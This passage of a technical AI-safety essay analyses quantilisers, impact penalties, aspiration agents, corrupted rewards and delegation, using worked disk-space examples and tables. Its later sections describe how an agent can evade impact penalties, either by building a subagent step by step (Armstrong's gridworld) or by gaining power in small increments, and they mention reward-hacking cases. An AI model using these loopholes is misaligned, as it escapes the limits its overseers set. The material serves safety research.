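| Quantilise by U alone | 7.15 | 14 | 14 | −6.85 | −6.85 |
| Penalised ranking | 6.15 | 5 | 14 | 1.15 | 6 |
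| Impact filter | 6.16 | 5.5 | 15.4 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Reweighted base | 6.28 | 7.7 | 20.7 | −1.44 | 5.54 |
| Impact-only base | 9.01 | 100 | None set by γ | −91.0 | 2.27 |
| Least-impact choice | 9 | 100 | None | −91 | 6 |

The least-impact choice ties for the best result when the measure covers every harm, but ties for the worst when the measure misses F. A designer who tested the least-impact choice only on harms the measure covers would have no reason to avoid it. The penalised ranking does as well as the least-impact choice when the measure is complete, and loses far less when it is incomplete.

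Comparing the constructions at a single q may favour some of them, so the next table gives each one its best q.

| Construction | Best q | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantilise by U alone | 0.70 | 1.19 |
| Penalised ranking | 0.61 | 3.10 |
| Impact filter | 0.67 | 3.10 |
| Reweighted base | 0.56 | 2.05 |
| Impact-only base | 1 | −26.2 |
| Least-impact choice | 0.01 or less | −90 |

*"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* argues that there is no principled way to set q. True value may drop sharply below some q in one situation and above some q in another, so no single q is safe if both situations are possible. In the post's example, an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, and the right amount of caution depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one. An impact measure wouldn't resolve this, because either effect is a large change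 compared with doing nothing.

Designers can choose q, however, if they know a limit on γ's average hidden cost. With a limit of 2.8, the guaranteed value is highest at q = 0.70 when ranking by U, as before, and at q = 0.69 when using the penalised ranking. The second choice has a slightly lower guarantee, 1.06 against 1.19, but its true value is 2.51, more than double. That figure is a fairer estimate of what the penalty adds here than the table's 3.10, because designers could actually find this q.

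The improvement depends on harmful plans having higher impact readings than useful ones. Suppose the measure counts altered files, and compressing the logs (C) alters many while deleting the old backups (D) removes only a few. C then has an impact of 6 and D an impact of 1, the reverse of the original readings. The best true value under the penalised ranking falls from 3.10 to 1.08, below the 1.19 from quantilising by U alone.

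That small deficit is partly due to setting λ = 1, which gives A, C and E all a penalised score of zero. Carey's definition of a quantiliser allows any order for tied plans, and the figure of 1.08 assumes that the agent keeps them in proportion to γ. At λ = 0.9 the best true value is 1.19, the same as without a penalty. At λ = 1.1 it is 1.75, but only with q = 0.99, where the agent copies the administrator in everything except wiping the disk. So the swap removes most of the benefit, but the exact loss depends on the settings. With q fixed at 0.2, the penalised ranking still does better than U alone (−3.15 against −6.85) because it still ranks E low.

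The six plans are an invented example to illustrate the mechanisms, and they don't show how often real impact measures resemble the original readings or the swapped ones. Combining the methods also gives designers more to get wrong, since they must choose q and γ as well as the three parts of a penalty that Lindner and colleagues found difficult.

### Capping the score and supplying safe plans

The earlier suggestion to leave the agent the tools for an easy, safe solution comes from work on low-impact AI, where it is combined with a capped score. For example, the designers ask for a single paperclip and leave steel, melting equipment and manipulator arms within the agent's reach. If people can see one safe plan that works, there are probably many similar ones, so a random choice among the high-scoring plans is likely to be safe.

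The cap and the supplies contribute separately. If the designers cap U at 6 in the disk-space example, plans C, D, E and F all tie for the top score. Their total probability is 0.30, so a 0.2-quantiliser that keeps tied plans in proportion to γ behaves like an uncapped 0.3-quantiliser. The cap raises its true value from −6.85 to −2.57.

Suppose the designers also install a good compression tool, and the administrator compresses the logs whenever he would otherwise have done nothing. C's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and the true value rises to 1.72. This approach uses no impact measure. Its weak point is the assumption that the safe plans outnumber the harmful ones that reach the same score, and the designers must judge for themselves whether that holds.

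### Aspirations in place of maximisation

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) combines limited optimisation with impact-like criteria without using a quantiliser. It gives the agent a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration set, instead of a score to maximise. For example, a user might want ten oranges or apples in total, at no more than one euro each. The agent succeeds if the expected totals fall within this range.

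At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely, then picks others that would move the expected totals back towards the acceptable range. It chooses among these candidates at random, giving the free choice as much probability as possible. If its model of the environment is correct and the task is feasible, the expected totals are guaranteed to fall within the range. The method requires an environment with finitely many states, none of which the agent can revisit.

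The agent uses the safety criteria to guide its free choice. One criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it tried. Another measures departure from a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against choosing the action that does best on these criteria, which is the mistake in the least-impact choice. They suggest picking an action at random, with each action's probability proportional to exp(−β × its weighted criteria), partly because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

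This rule resembles the impact-only base when impact is the only criterion. Adding the default-policy criterion can turn it into the reweighted base. For a single decision, that criterion is the logarithm of the ratio of an estimated probability for the action to the default policy's probability. The exponential turns this into a factor equal to the default probability raised to a power. With the right weight, the power is 1, and the rule multiplies the default probability by exp(−β × impact), as in the third construction.

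The aspiration itself doesn't limit hidden cost. Suppose the disk-space agent's aspiration is an average U of 6. If its free choice is F, with a U of 9, it could balance this with B, which has a U of 4. Choosing F 40% of the time and B the rest would meet the aspiration exactly, but the agent would then choose F 40 times as often as the administrator does, and the expected hidden cost would be 40. An aspiration that also covered damage to the other team's files would prevent this, but somebody would have to include that damage in it.

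Dima and colleagues distinguish their agents from quantilisers, which allow every result above a threshold. An aspiration can also exclude results that are too high, and it can cover several quantities without combining them into one score. Their numerical experiments test how quickly the algorithm finds the reference policies it needs, so they are not evidence that the safety criteria reduce harm.

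### Non-linear combinations of objectives

The penalised ranking subtracts impact at a constant rate, so a high enough U can outweigh any amount of impact. To make this harder, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, transform a task reward and a low-impact reward before adding them. In their most successful version, a value x becomes ln(x + 1) if it is positive and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise, so further gains add less and less to the total while losses reduce it exponentially.

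If U is the task reward and −I is the low-impact reward, C has a total of 0.23 in the disk-space example, while D falls to −400 and E to about −22,000. F still comes first with 2.30, so an agent that maximises this total overwrites the other team's files. A 0.2-quantiliser that ranks actions by the total chooses F 5% of the time and C 95%, as with the linear penalty. The exponential loss is better at preventing an enormous U from outweighing a serious measured impact, but it doesn't protect against impacts that the measure misses.

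Smith and colleagues compared four such transformations with an existing method that secures the low-impact reward up to a threshold and only then pursues the task. That method resembles an impact filter followed by maximisation. Smith and colleagues argue that a smooth trade-off is better when nobody can specify the right threshold in advance. They ran the tests in four gridworlds, where the agent delivered breakable or unbreakable bottles, pushed a box, or went through doors it was supposed to close.

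After 5,000 training episodes, all five methods performed about equally well, so the comparison concerns mistakes made while learning. The log-exponential version did best across the widest range of settings but was not a clear winner. With breakable bottles it scored 5.57 on a combined measure of task success and side effects, against 2.55 for the threshold method. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 100, the scores were 5.38 and 2.04. When they multiplied the low-impact reward by 100 instead, the log-exponential version fell to −4.33, below the threshold method's −0.21. In the box game, all five methods scored about −15 when they divided the low-impact reward by 100. Transforming the rewards therefore made the agents less sensitive to some errors of scale, but designers still need to choose a weight.

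With many objectives, every action may do badly on at least one of them, so the agent may do nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help when an action is acceptable under a simple sum but not under the non-linear total, and no other usable plan exists. This would be a sensible addition to a penalised quantiliser too, though none of their agents was a quantiliser.

### Impact as one of several ranked objectives

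In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives low impact strict priority over the task. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five separate objectives, from most to least important: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact objective adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that cannot observe everything. It measures how much an action changes the expected value of the auxiliary goals under the agent's beliefs.

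The weights have to be far enough apart that success at a lower objective never makes up for failure at a higher one. If task reward lies between −B and B, it can vary by at most 2B. For low impact to take priority, the smallest possible impact penalty has to outweigh that whole range. Nayebi therefore requires

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅,

where α₄ and α₅ are the weights on low impact and task reward, and |c_min| in effect is the smallest penalty for any impact at all.

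The condition is strict, as these two objectives alone show. In the disk-space example, B is 10. Dividing the impact readings by 10 puts them on Nayebi's scale from 0 to 1, so the smallest nonzero penalty is 0.1. α₄ must then be more than 200 times α₅, which means a λ above 20 in the original units. At that λ, every useful plan scores below zero, and the agent chooses F. If the measure covered F, the agent would do nothing.

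As another safeguard, the full scheme's highest-priority objective makes the agent wait for a person before acting. In Nayebi's one-round game, the agent can act at once, wait for a person to allow or stop the action, or switch itself off. He proves that the best policy always waits, is truthful and has no measured impact. If the learned objectives and the planning are slightly inaccurate, the probability of breaking any of these rules is at most a constant multiple of the total error.

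F can satisfy this theorem because its zero reading is what the impact objective specifies. The error that the theorem covers is the difference between the objectives as designed and as learned, not between the objectives as designed and what people want. A person could still stop the agent when it proposed F. But Nayebi's proof that people benefit on average assumes that they stop any action with a lower expected value than switching the agent off, so the administrator would have to realise what F does.

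Nayebi's agent still maximises, so there is no limit on how much more often it takes a rare action than a person would. Designers could use his weighted sum to rank plans for a quantiliser, which would take any action at most 1/q times as often as a person. But they would lose the exact guarantee of deference, because a quantiliser keeps some lower-ranked actions whenever the top-ranked ones have a total probability below q. It may be better to apply deference as a fixed rule outside the quantiliser and rank only the choices where an occasional mistake is acceptable.

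### Missing experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested quantilisation and an impact penalty together. Carey tested quantilisers without a penalty, and the gridworld and SafeLife studies tested penalties on maximisers.

A useful experiment would compare four agents on the same task: a maximiser, a penalised maximiser, a quantiliser and a quantiliser with a penalised ranking. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues suggested a suitable environment, an Atari-like game with glitches that an agent could exploit through a clever series of moves. They wanted to find methods that score highly without using the glitches. To test the combination, the game's designers would also need to add side effects, including some deliberately left out of the impact measure, and vary how often those appear in the recordings of human play used as γ.

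## Long tasks and delegated work

The quantiliser's limit on harm applies to a single draw from γ, and an impact penalty is easiest to define for a single action. But an agent that looks after a server for a year takes thousands of actions and may start other programs that act for it.

### Quantilising each step or the whole task

If an agent quantilises afresh at every step, its density ratios multiply. At q = 0.5, each action can be up to twice as likely as under γ, so a given sequence of ten actions can be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. If the agent instead draws once from the top half of complete policies, the ratio for any sequence is at most 2.

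The multiplication matters when harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose deleting the old backups does damage only if it happens on three runs in a row, because the third deletion removes the last good copy. The administrator deletes backups 8% of the time, so three deletions in a row have a probability of about 0.05%. A 0.2-quantiliser that chooses separately on each run deletes them 40% of the time, which raises the probability of three in a row to 6.4%, or 125 times higher. Quantilising once over all three runs would keep that probability below 0.26%.

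When the costs of separate actions add up, choosing step by step doesn't weaken the guarantee further. Each run's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the administrator's, and so is the total. This assumes that one run doesn't change the situation in the next. Otherwise the agent can drift into situations that the administrator rarely faces, where the administrator's habits may be careless and the designers have few records to check.

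MIRI reported Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Taylor also looked at a series of independent games whose scores and costs add up. The disk-space example shows a drawback of quantilising once over the whole series. With q = 0.5, an agent that quantilises each of ten jobs separately has an average U of 5.66 per job. If it quantilises once over all ten, the average is about 4.3, and over a hundred jobs about 3.85, barely above the administrator's 3.63. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over a long series, so the top half of the administrator's hundred-job records looks much like the bottom half. If costs add up, quantilising over the whole series reduces performance without lowering the ceiling on cost.

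Making each step milder has the same drawback. To hold the ratio for ten steps at 2, the agent would have to sample from the top 93% of γ at every step, which is close to imitation.

Quantilising over policies is also hard to compute, because a policy has to name an action for every situation that might arise. If the server can be in either of two conditions before each of ten jobs, there are 2,046 possible histories to plan for, and with six plans available for each, the number of policies has almost 1,600 digits. Sampling avoids listing them all, since the agent needs only a few times 1/q draws from γ. But each draw is a model of how a person would handle the entire task, and the agent has to forecast its average result over many possible courses of events. It can't just rank finished runs by score, because that would select for luck it can't repeat.

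### Settling on one good state

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) avoid the compounding by having the agent make one random choice and stick to it. They study agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

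Without further assumptions, no agent can do well. For every environment there is a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to produce the same observations. An agent can't tell the two apart, so its worst-case regret (the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment) is at least half the greatest possible. Everitt and colleagues therefore make four assumptions:

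1. At most a share ε of the states are corrupt.
2. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap.
3. It can stay in any state it likes.
4. High rewards are common. At least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

Their agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least t, and stays there. By the fourth assumption, at least a share 1 − t of all states pass the threshold. At most a share ε are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most ε/(1 − t), and the agent's average true reward is at least

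t × (1 − ε/(1 − t)).

This bound is highest at t = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of reward per step. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost all the reward, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the corruption.

The result is proved, but it is a different guarantee from Taylor's. The base distribution here is uniform over states, so all the protection comes from the assumption that corrupt states are rare, and none from people's habits. It therefore matters whether the agent samples states or policies. If it cannot stay in one place and samples among high-scoring policies, most of them may be different ways of visiting a single corrupt state that has many routes in and out.

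Everitt and colleagues' general version requires the sampled policies to earn their reward from separate sets of states. It also has a proved bound, but the bound is weak when the agent must spend much of its time travelling between rewarding states. They describe this version as unsuitable for practical use because the agent would have to estimate the value of every stationary policy. The separate-states requirement is unnecessary with a human γ, because if people visit the corrupt state with probability p, a policy-level quantiliser visits it with probability at most p/q, however many routes lead there.

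They also ran the simple agent in a small gridworld. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its softmax version chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated value.

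| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantiliser, t = 0.2 | Quantiliser, t = 0.5 | Quantiliser, t = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantiliser did about as well as a fair draw between the goals and the corrupt tile, which would average 0.60 and 0.72 respectively. The first row is odd because empty tiles had a reward of 0.1, so all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, and a fair draw between them would average 0.45 every time. The programmed agent probably differed from the one in the theorem. The results also varied greatly between runs, because an agent that settles permanently on one tile either does well or earns almost nothing.

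Everitt and colleagues return to a less artificial case, the racing boat that went round in circles. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so they speculate, without testing it, that a quantilising agent could give up that 20% and choose among many winning policies.

### Quantilal policies

Vanessa Kosoy found a way to quantilise over a long task without listing policies. She uses a finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions, and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The designers know the process and a reference policy σ, which serves as γ. Each state also has a non-negative penalty, but the designers know only that its average under σ is at most k.

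Let Z_π(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps discounted. Kosoy proved that the policy's guaranteed value is

E_π[reward] − k × max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

A quantilal policy maximises the same quantity as in a single decision, E_Q[U] − k/q, except that the density ratio now compares time spent in states instead of choices of action. An agent can't spread its time over states however it likes, because the environment limits where it can go. So no simple rule, such as taking the top tenth of a ranking, will find a quantilal policy.

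Kosoy showed that such a policy always exists and needs no memory of the past with the usual geometric discount. It may have to be random, whereas a maximiser can always choose a deterministic policy. She also showed that linear programming can approximate it to any accuracy, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) extends this to an exact solution. So quantilising a whole task is not fundamentally harder than maximising over it, at least in this setting.

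The result depends heavily on the setting. Hidden cost must be assigned to individual states, so a harm such as the third backup deletion in a row is covered only if the state records how many good copies remain. Recording more history or detail quickly increases the number of states. A hundred yes-or-no facts about a room give 2¹⁰⁰ states, and an algorithm that is polynomial in that number is useless in practice. Kosoy listed unknown environments and continuous states as future work.

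Designers could add an impact penalty by subtracting λI from the reward, if the state includes the information needed to compute I. The ceiling on hidden cost would still hold, as it does for the penalised ranking. In the disk-space example, an agent using that ranking with q = 0.2 and λ = 1 never deletes the backups, so three deletions in a row can't happen. But it overwrites the other team's files on 5% of runs. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one such loss is 40%, compared with about 10% for the administrator.

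### Late effects and small changes

Inaction rollouts let an impact measure detect delayed harm, such as a program the agent schedules to delete the backups overnight. *(In)action rollouts* generalises them to simulate any fixed policy, not only inaction.

A penalty based on a rollout misses harm that occurs after the simulation ends, so a 20-step rollout doesn't penalise a deletion at step 21. Discounting has a similar effect. At 0.9 per step, harm 50 steps away has about 0.5% of its full weight. The ceiling on hidden harm has no time limit, because c includes all the harm an action eventually does. Quantilising therefore limits harm that occurs after the rollout ends, as long as people seldom take the actions that cause it.

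A hard limit on the impact of each action doesn't limit the total impact of many small actions, so designers would need a budget for the whole task. A penalty that adds up over steps handles this better. If the world would stand still without the agent, splitting a large change into small ones doesn't reduce the total penalty under unscaled AUP, because the sizes of the small changes add up to at least the size of the large one (apart from discounting).

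The scaled version of AUP divides each change by the agent's current ability. Scaling makes λ easier to choose, but it also lets an agent reduce its total penalty by gaining power gradually. An agent that multiplies its ability by 1,000 in one step has a penalty of 999. If it grows by 1% at a time, it needs about 700 steps, each with a penalty of 0.01, for a total of about 7.

A quantiliser that chooses step by step wouldn't stop small gains from accumulating, since people make 1% gains all the time. A policy-level quantiliser would, if people very rarely let such gains accumulate a thousandfold. The two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses here only when the agent applies the quantile to the whole task.

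The argument about splitting changes also relied on the assumption that nothing happens while the agent waits. An agent can make that assumption false by building something that acts in its place.

### Successors

Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem robust delegation. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor has all the power before building it, because it decides what to build, and very little afterwards. Even a helper with a narrow job can be dangerous. They imagine an agent whose goal is to save the world, which starts a subagent whose only goal is to make money. The subagent then proposes plans that look profitable but would destroy the world.

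A quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that quantilise. It ranks plans by expected U, and a plan to start a maximiser of U normally scores higher than a plan to start another quantiliser. Among quantilising successors, those with a smaller q rank higher. Mildness therefore tends to be lost when a quantiliser delegates to a successor it builds.

How often a quantiliser builds a maximiser depends on how often people do so under γ. For instance, a seventh plan in the disk-space example could be to write a program that maximises U and leave it in charge. If the administrator would do this once in a thousand times, a 0.2-quantiliser does it at most once in 200. The bound is proved, but the administrator's low rate is an assumption, and it becomes less plausible as people get used to handing work to automated systems.

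If the successor quantilises with the same γ and q and carries out the job itself, delegation weakens the safety guarantee only slightly. The successor takes a harmful action a with probability at most γ(a)/q, and the first agent might have taken it directly with at most the same probability, so the upper bound on the probability of a at most doubles.

The bound's comparison between a person and an agent is also valid only if "start a helper program" means the same thing for each. People usually start weak helpers. An agent that understands programming much better could write a far more capable one, so the harm done by people's helpers would be a poor guide to the harm its helper could do. Designers would have to treat each program as a separate action, with its own probability under γ.

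Building a maximiser may take many ordinary steps. If it takes ten, and people take each one 10% of the time, independently of the others, they complete all ten once in ten billion attempts. A 0.2-quantiliser that chooses step by step could take each step half the time, and would then complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. A 0.2-quantiliser over whole policies would do so at most once in two billion. Quantilising over whole policies therefore keeps this outcome rare, but it is hard to compute.

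Demski and Garrabrant warn that any search over a space rich enough to contain agents may find one, producing an optimiser that nobody meant to build. A quantiliser that draws computer programs from γ and keeps the high scorers is such a search, though the density ratio still limits how much more often it returns a given program than γ does.

### Subagents that escape the measure

AUP does not reliably solve this problem, even though it penalises gains in ability and a powerful servant is a gain in ability. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent can get round the penalty. In its example, an agent in a gridworld earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button eight moves away. The parts of a second robot, the subagent, are beside the agent.

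With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent proceeds like this:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. Its own shortest route to the red button is unchanged, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the subagent to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the agent would like done.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. The agent could still walk straight to the red button before the subagent interfered, so there is again no penalty.
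4. It does nothing from then on. The stepwise penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

Two turns later, the subagent is free to do anything. The measure covers only what the agent itself could achieve, and it doesn't count the subagent's later actions as the agent's.

Rollouts close part of the gap. If they simulate a policy the agent does not actually follow, the subagent can be programmed to behave well whenever the agent follows the simulated policy and to ignore all limits otherwise. This trick fails if the rollouts simulate inaction, because the agent also does nothing in reality. The subagent's later behaviour then appears in the simulation, which has the same effect as switching to an ordinary inaction baseline when the subagent is created.

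Even then, limiting what the agent is able to do restricts the subagent's actions less than the agent's own. In one of Armstrong's layouts, the short way to the blue button passes close to the red one. The agent would be penalised for taking it, because being near the red button increases its ability to press it, so it takes a 28-move detour. A subagent can take the short way in nine moves. With a discount of 0.9 per move, that raises the reward from 0.05 to 0.39, before discounting for the time spent building the subagent. The subagent still can't press the red button, since the agent could then achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting.

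This works only if the subagent doesn't obey the agent. If it did, the agent could order it to move onto the red button, and the subagent's powers would count as the agent's own. So AUP's penalty on gains in ability discourages building an obedient maximiser but not an independent one, which is close to the opposite of what designers want.

Penalties on losses are harder to evade by using a subagent. In another layout, the agent can make the subagent mobile only by giving up its own legs. The agent then can't reach the red button, and it incurs a penalty unless the subagent will take orders. Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than the measure permits, but not weaker. He thinks this undermines AUP, which is meant to limit power, much more than relative reachability, which is meant to keep other states within reach.

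AUP normally penalises both gains and losses, so the agent needs a subagent that it controls in some respects and not in others. Armstrong compares this with keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card. In his extreme case, the subagent locks the agent in a box and promises to obey orders that the agent will never give. An *Appendix* to his series adds that a powerful subagent has many ways to hold the agent's expected rewards steady and so keep the penalty very low.

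These worked constructions show that the loophole exists in the small games, and Armstrong also gives a mathematical argument that it is general. He conjectures that a real, intelligent agent could satisfy the constraints from a large set of auxiliary goals at once. He notes that the agent wouldn't need a penalty of zero, only one lower than it would get by doing the job itself.

One commenter replied that inaction rollouts already penalise the creation of a subagent. The world changes in the simulation with the subagent and stays the same in the one without it, so a suitable auxiliary goal registers the difference. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong answered that this requires a general way to identify subagents, which he feels is impossible. He added that the penalty for creating a subagent must also exceed the penalty for not creating one.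 The commenter disputed the first point, saying that the designers need only recognise the state before the subagent exists, but accepted that creating one can benefit the agent. The rollouts do seem to detect a difference, but creating the subagent may still be worthwhile for the agent.

Another participant thought the loophole arose because the measure doesn't distinguish subagents from people, and doubted that any simple formula could settle who is responsible for what. For example, who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase depends partly on Carl's age. A third participant called responsibility a red herring and thought simple measures had already scaled well to complex environments. But that evidence comes from agents that couldn't build other agents, so it doesn't apply to this loophole.

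Armstrong sees a problem broader than subagents. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its future actions. A robot that disables its ability to turn can walk straight past the red button without a penalty, because it can no longer turn to press the button.

Adding AUP to a quantiliser therefore gives little protection against this kind of delegation, and could make it somewhat more likely by moving the independent subagent up the ranking, as the penalty did with plan F. A quantiliser over whole policies would build the subagent at most 1/q times as often as people would, regardless of what the impact measure missed, and people have no impact penalty to escape, so they lack that reason to build it. A separate rule against starting new agents without permission would also help, as long as somebody could recognise a new agent. In Armstrong's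 examples, a new agent might be as simple as a boulder rolling in the right direction.
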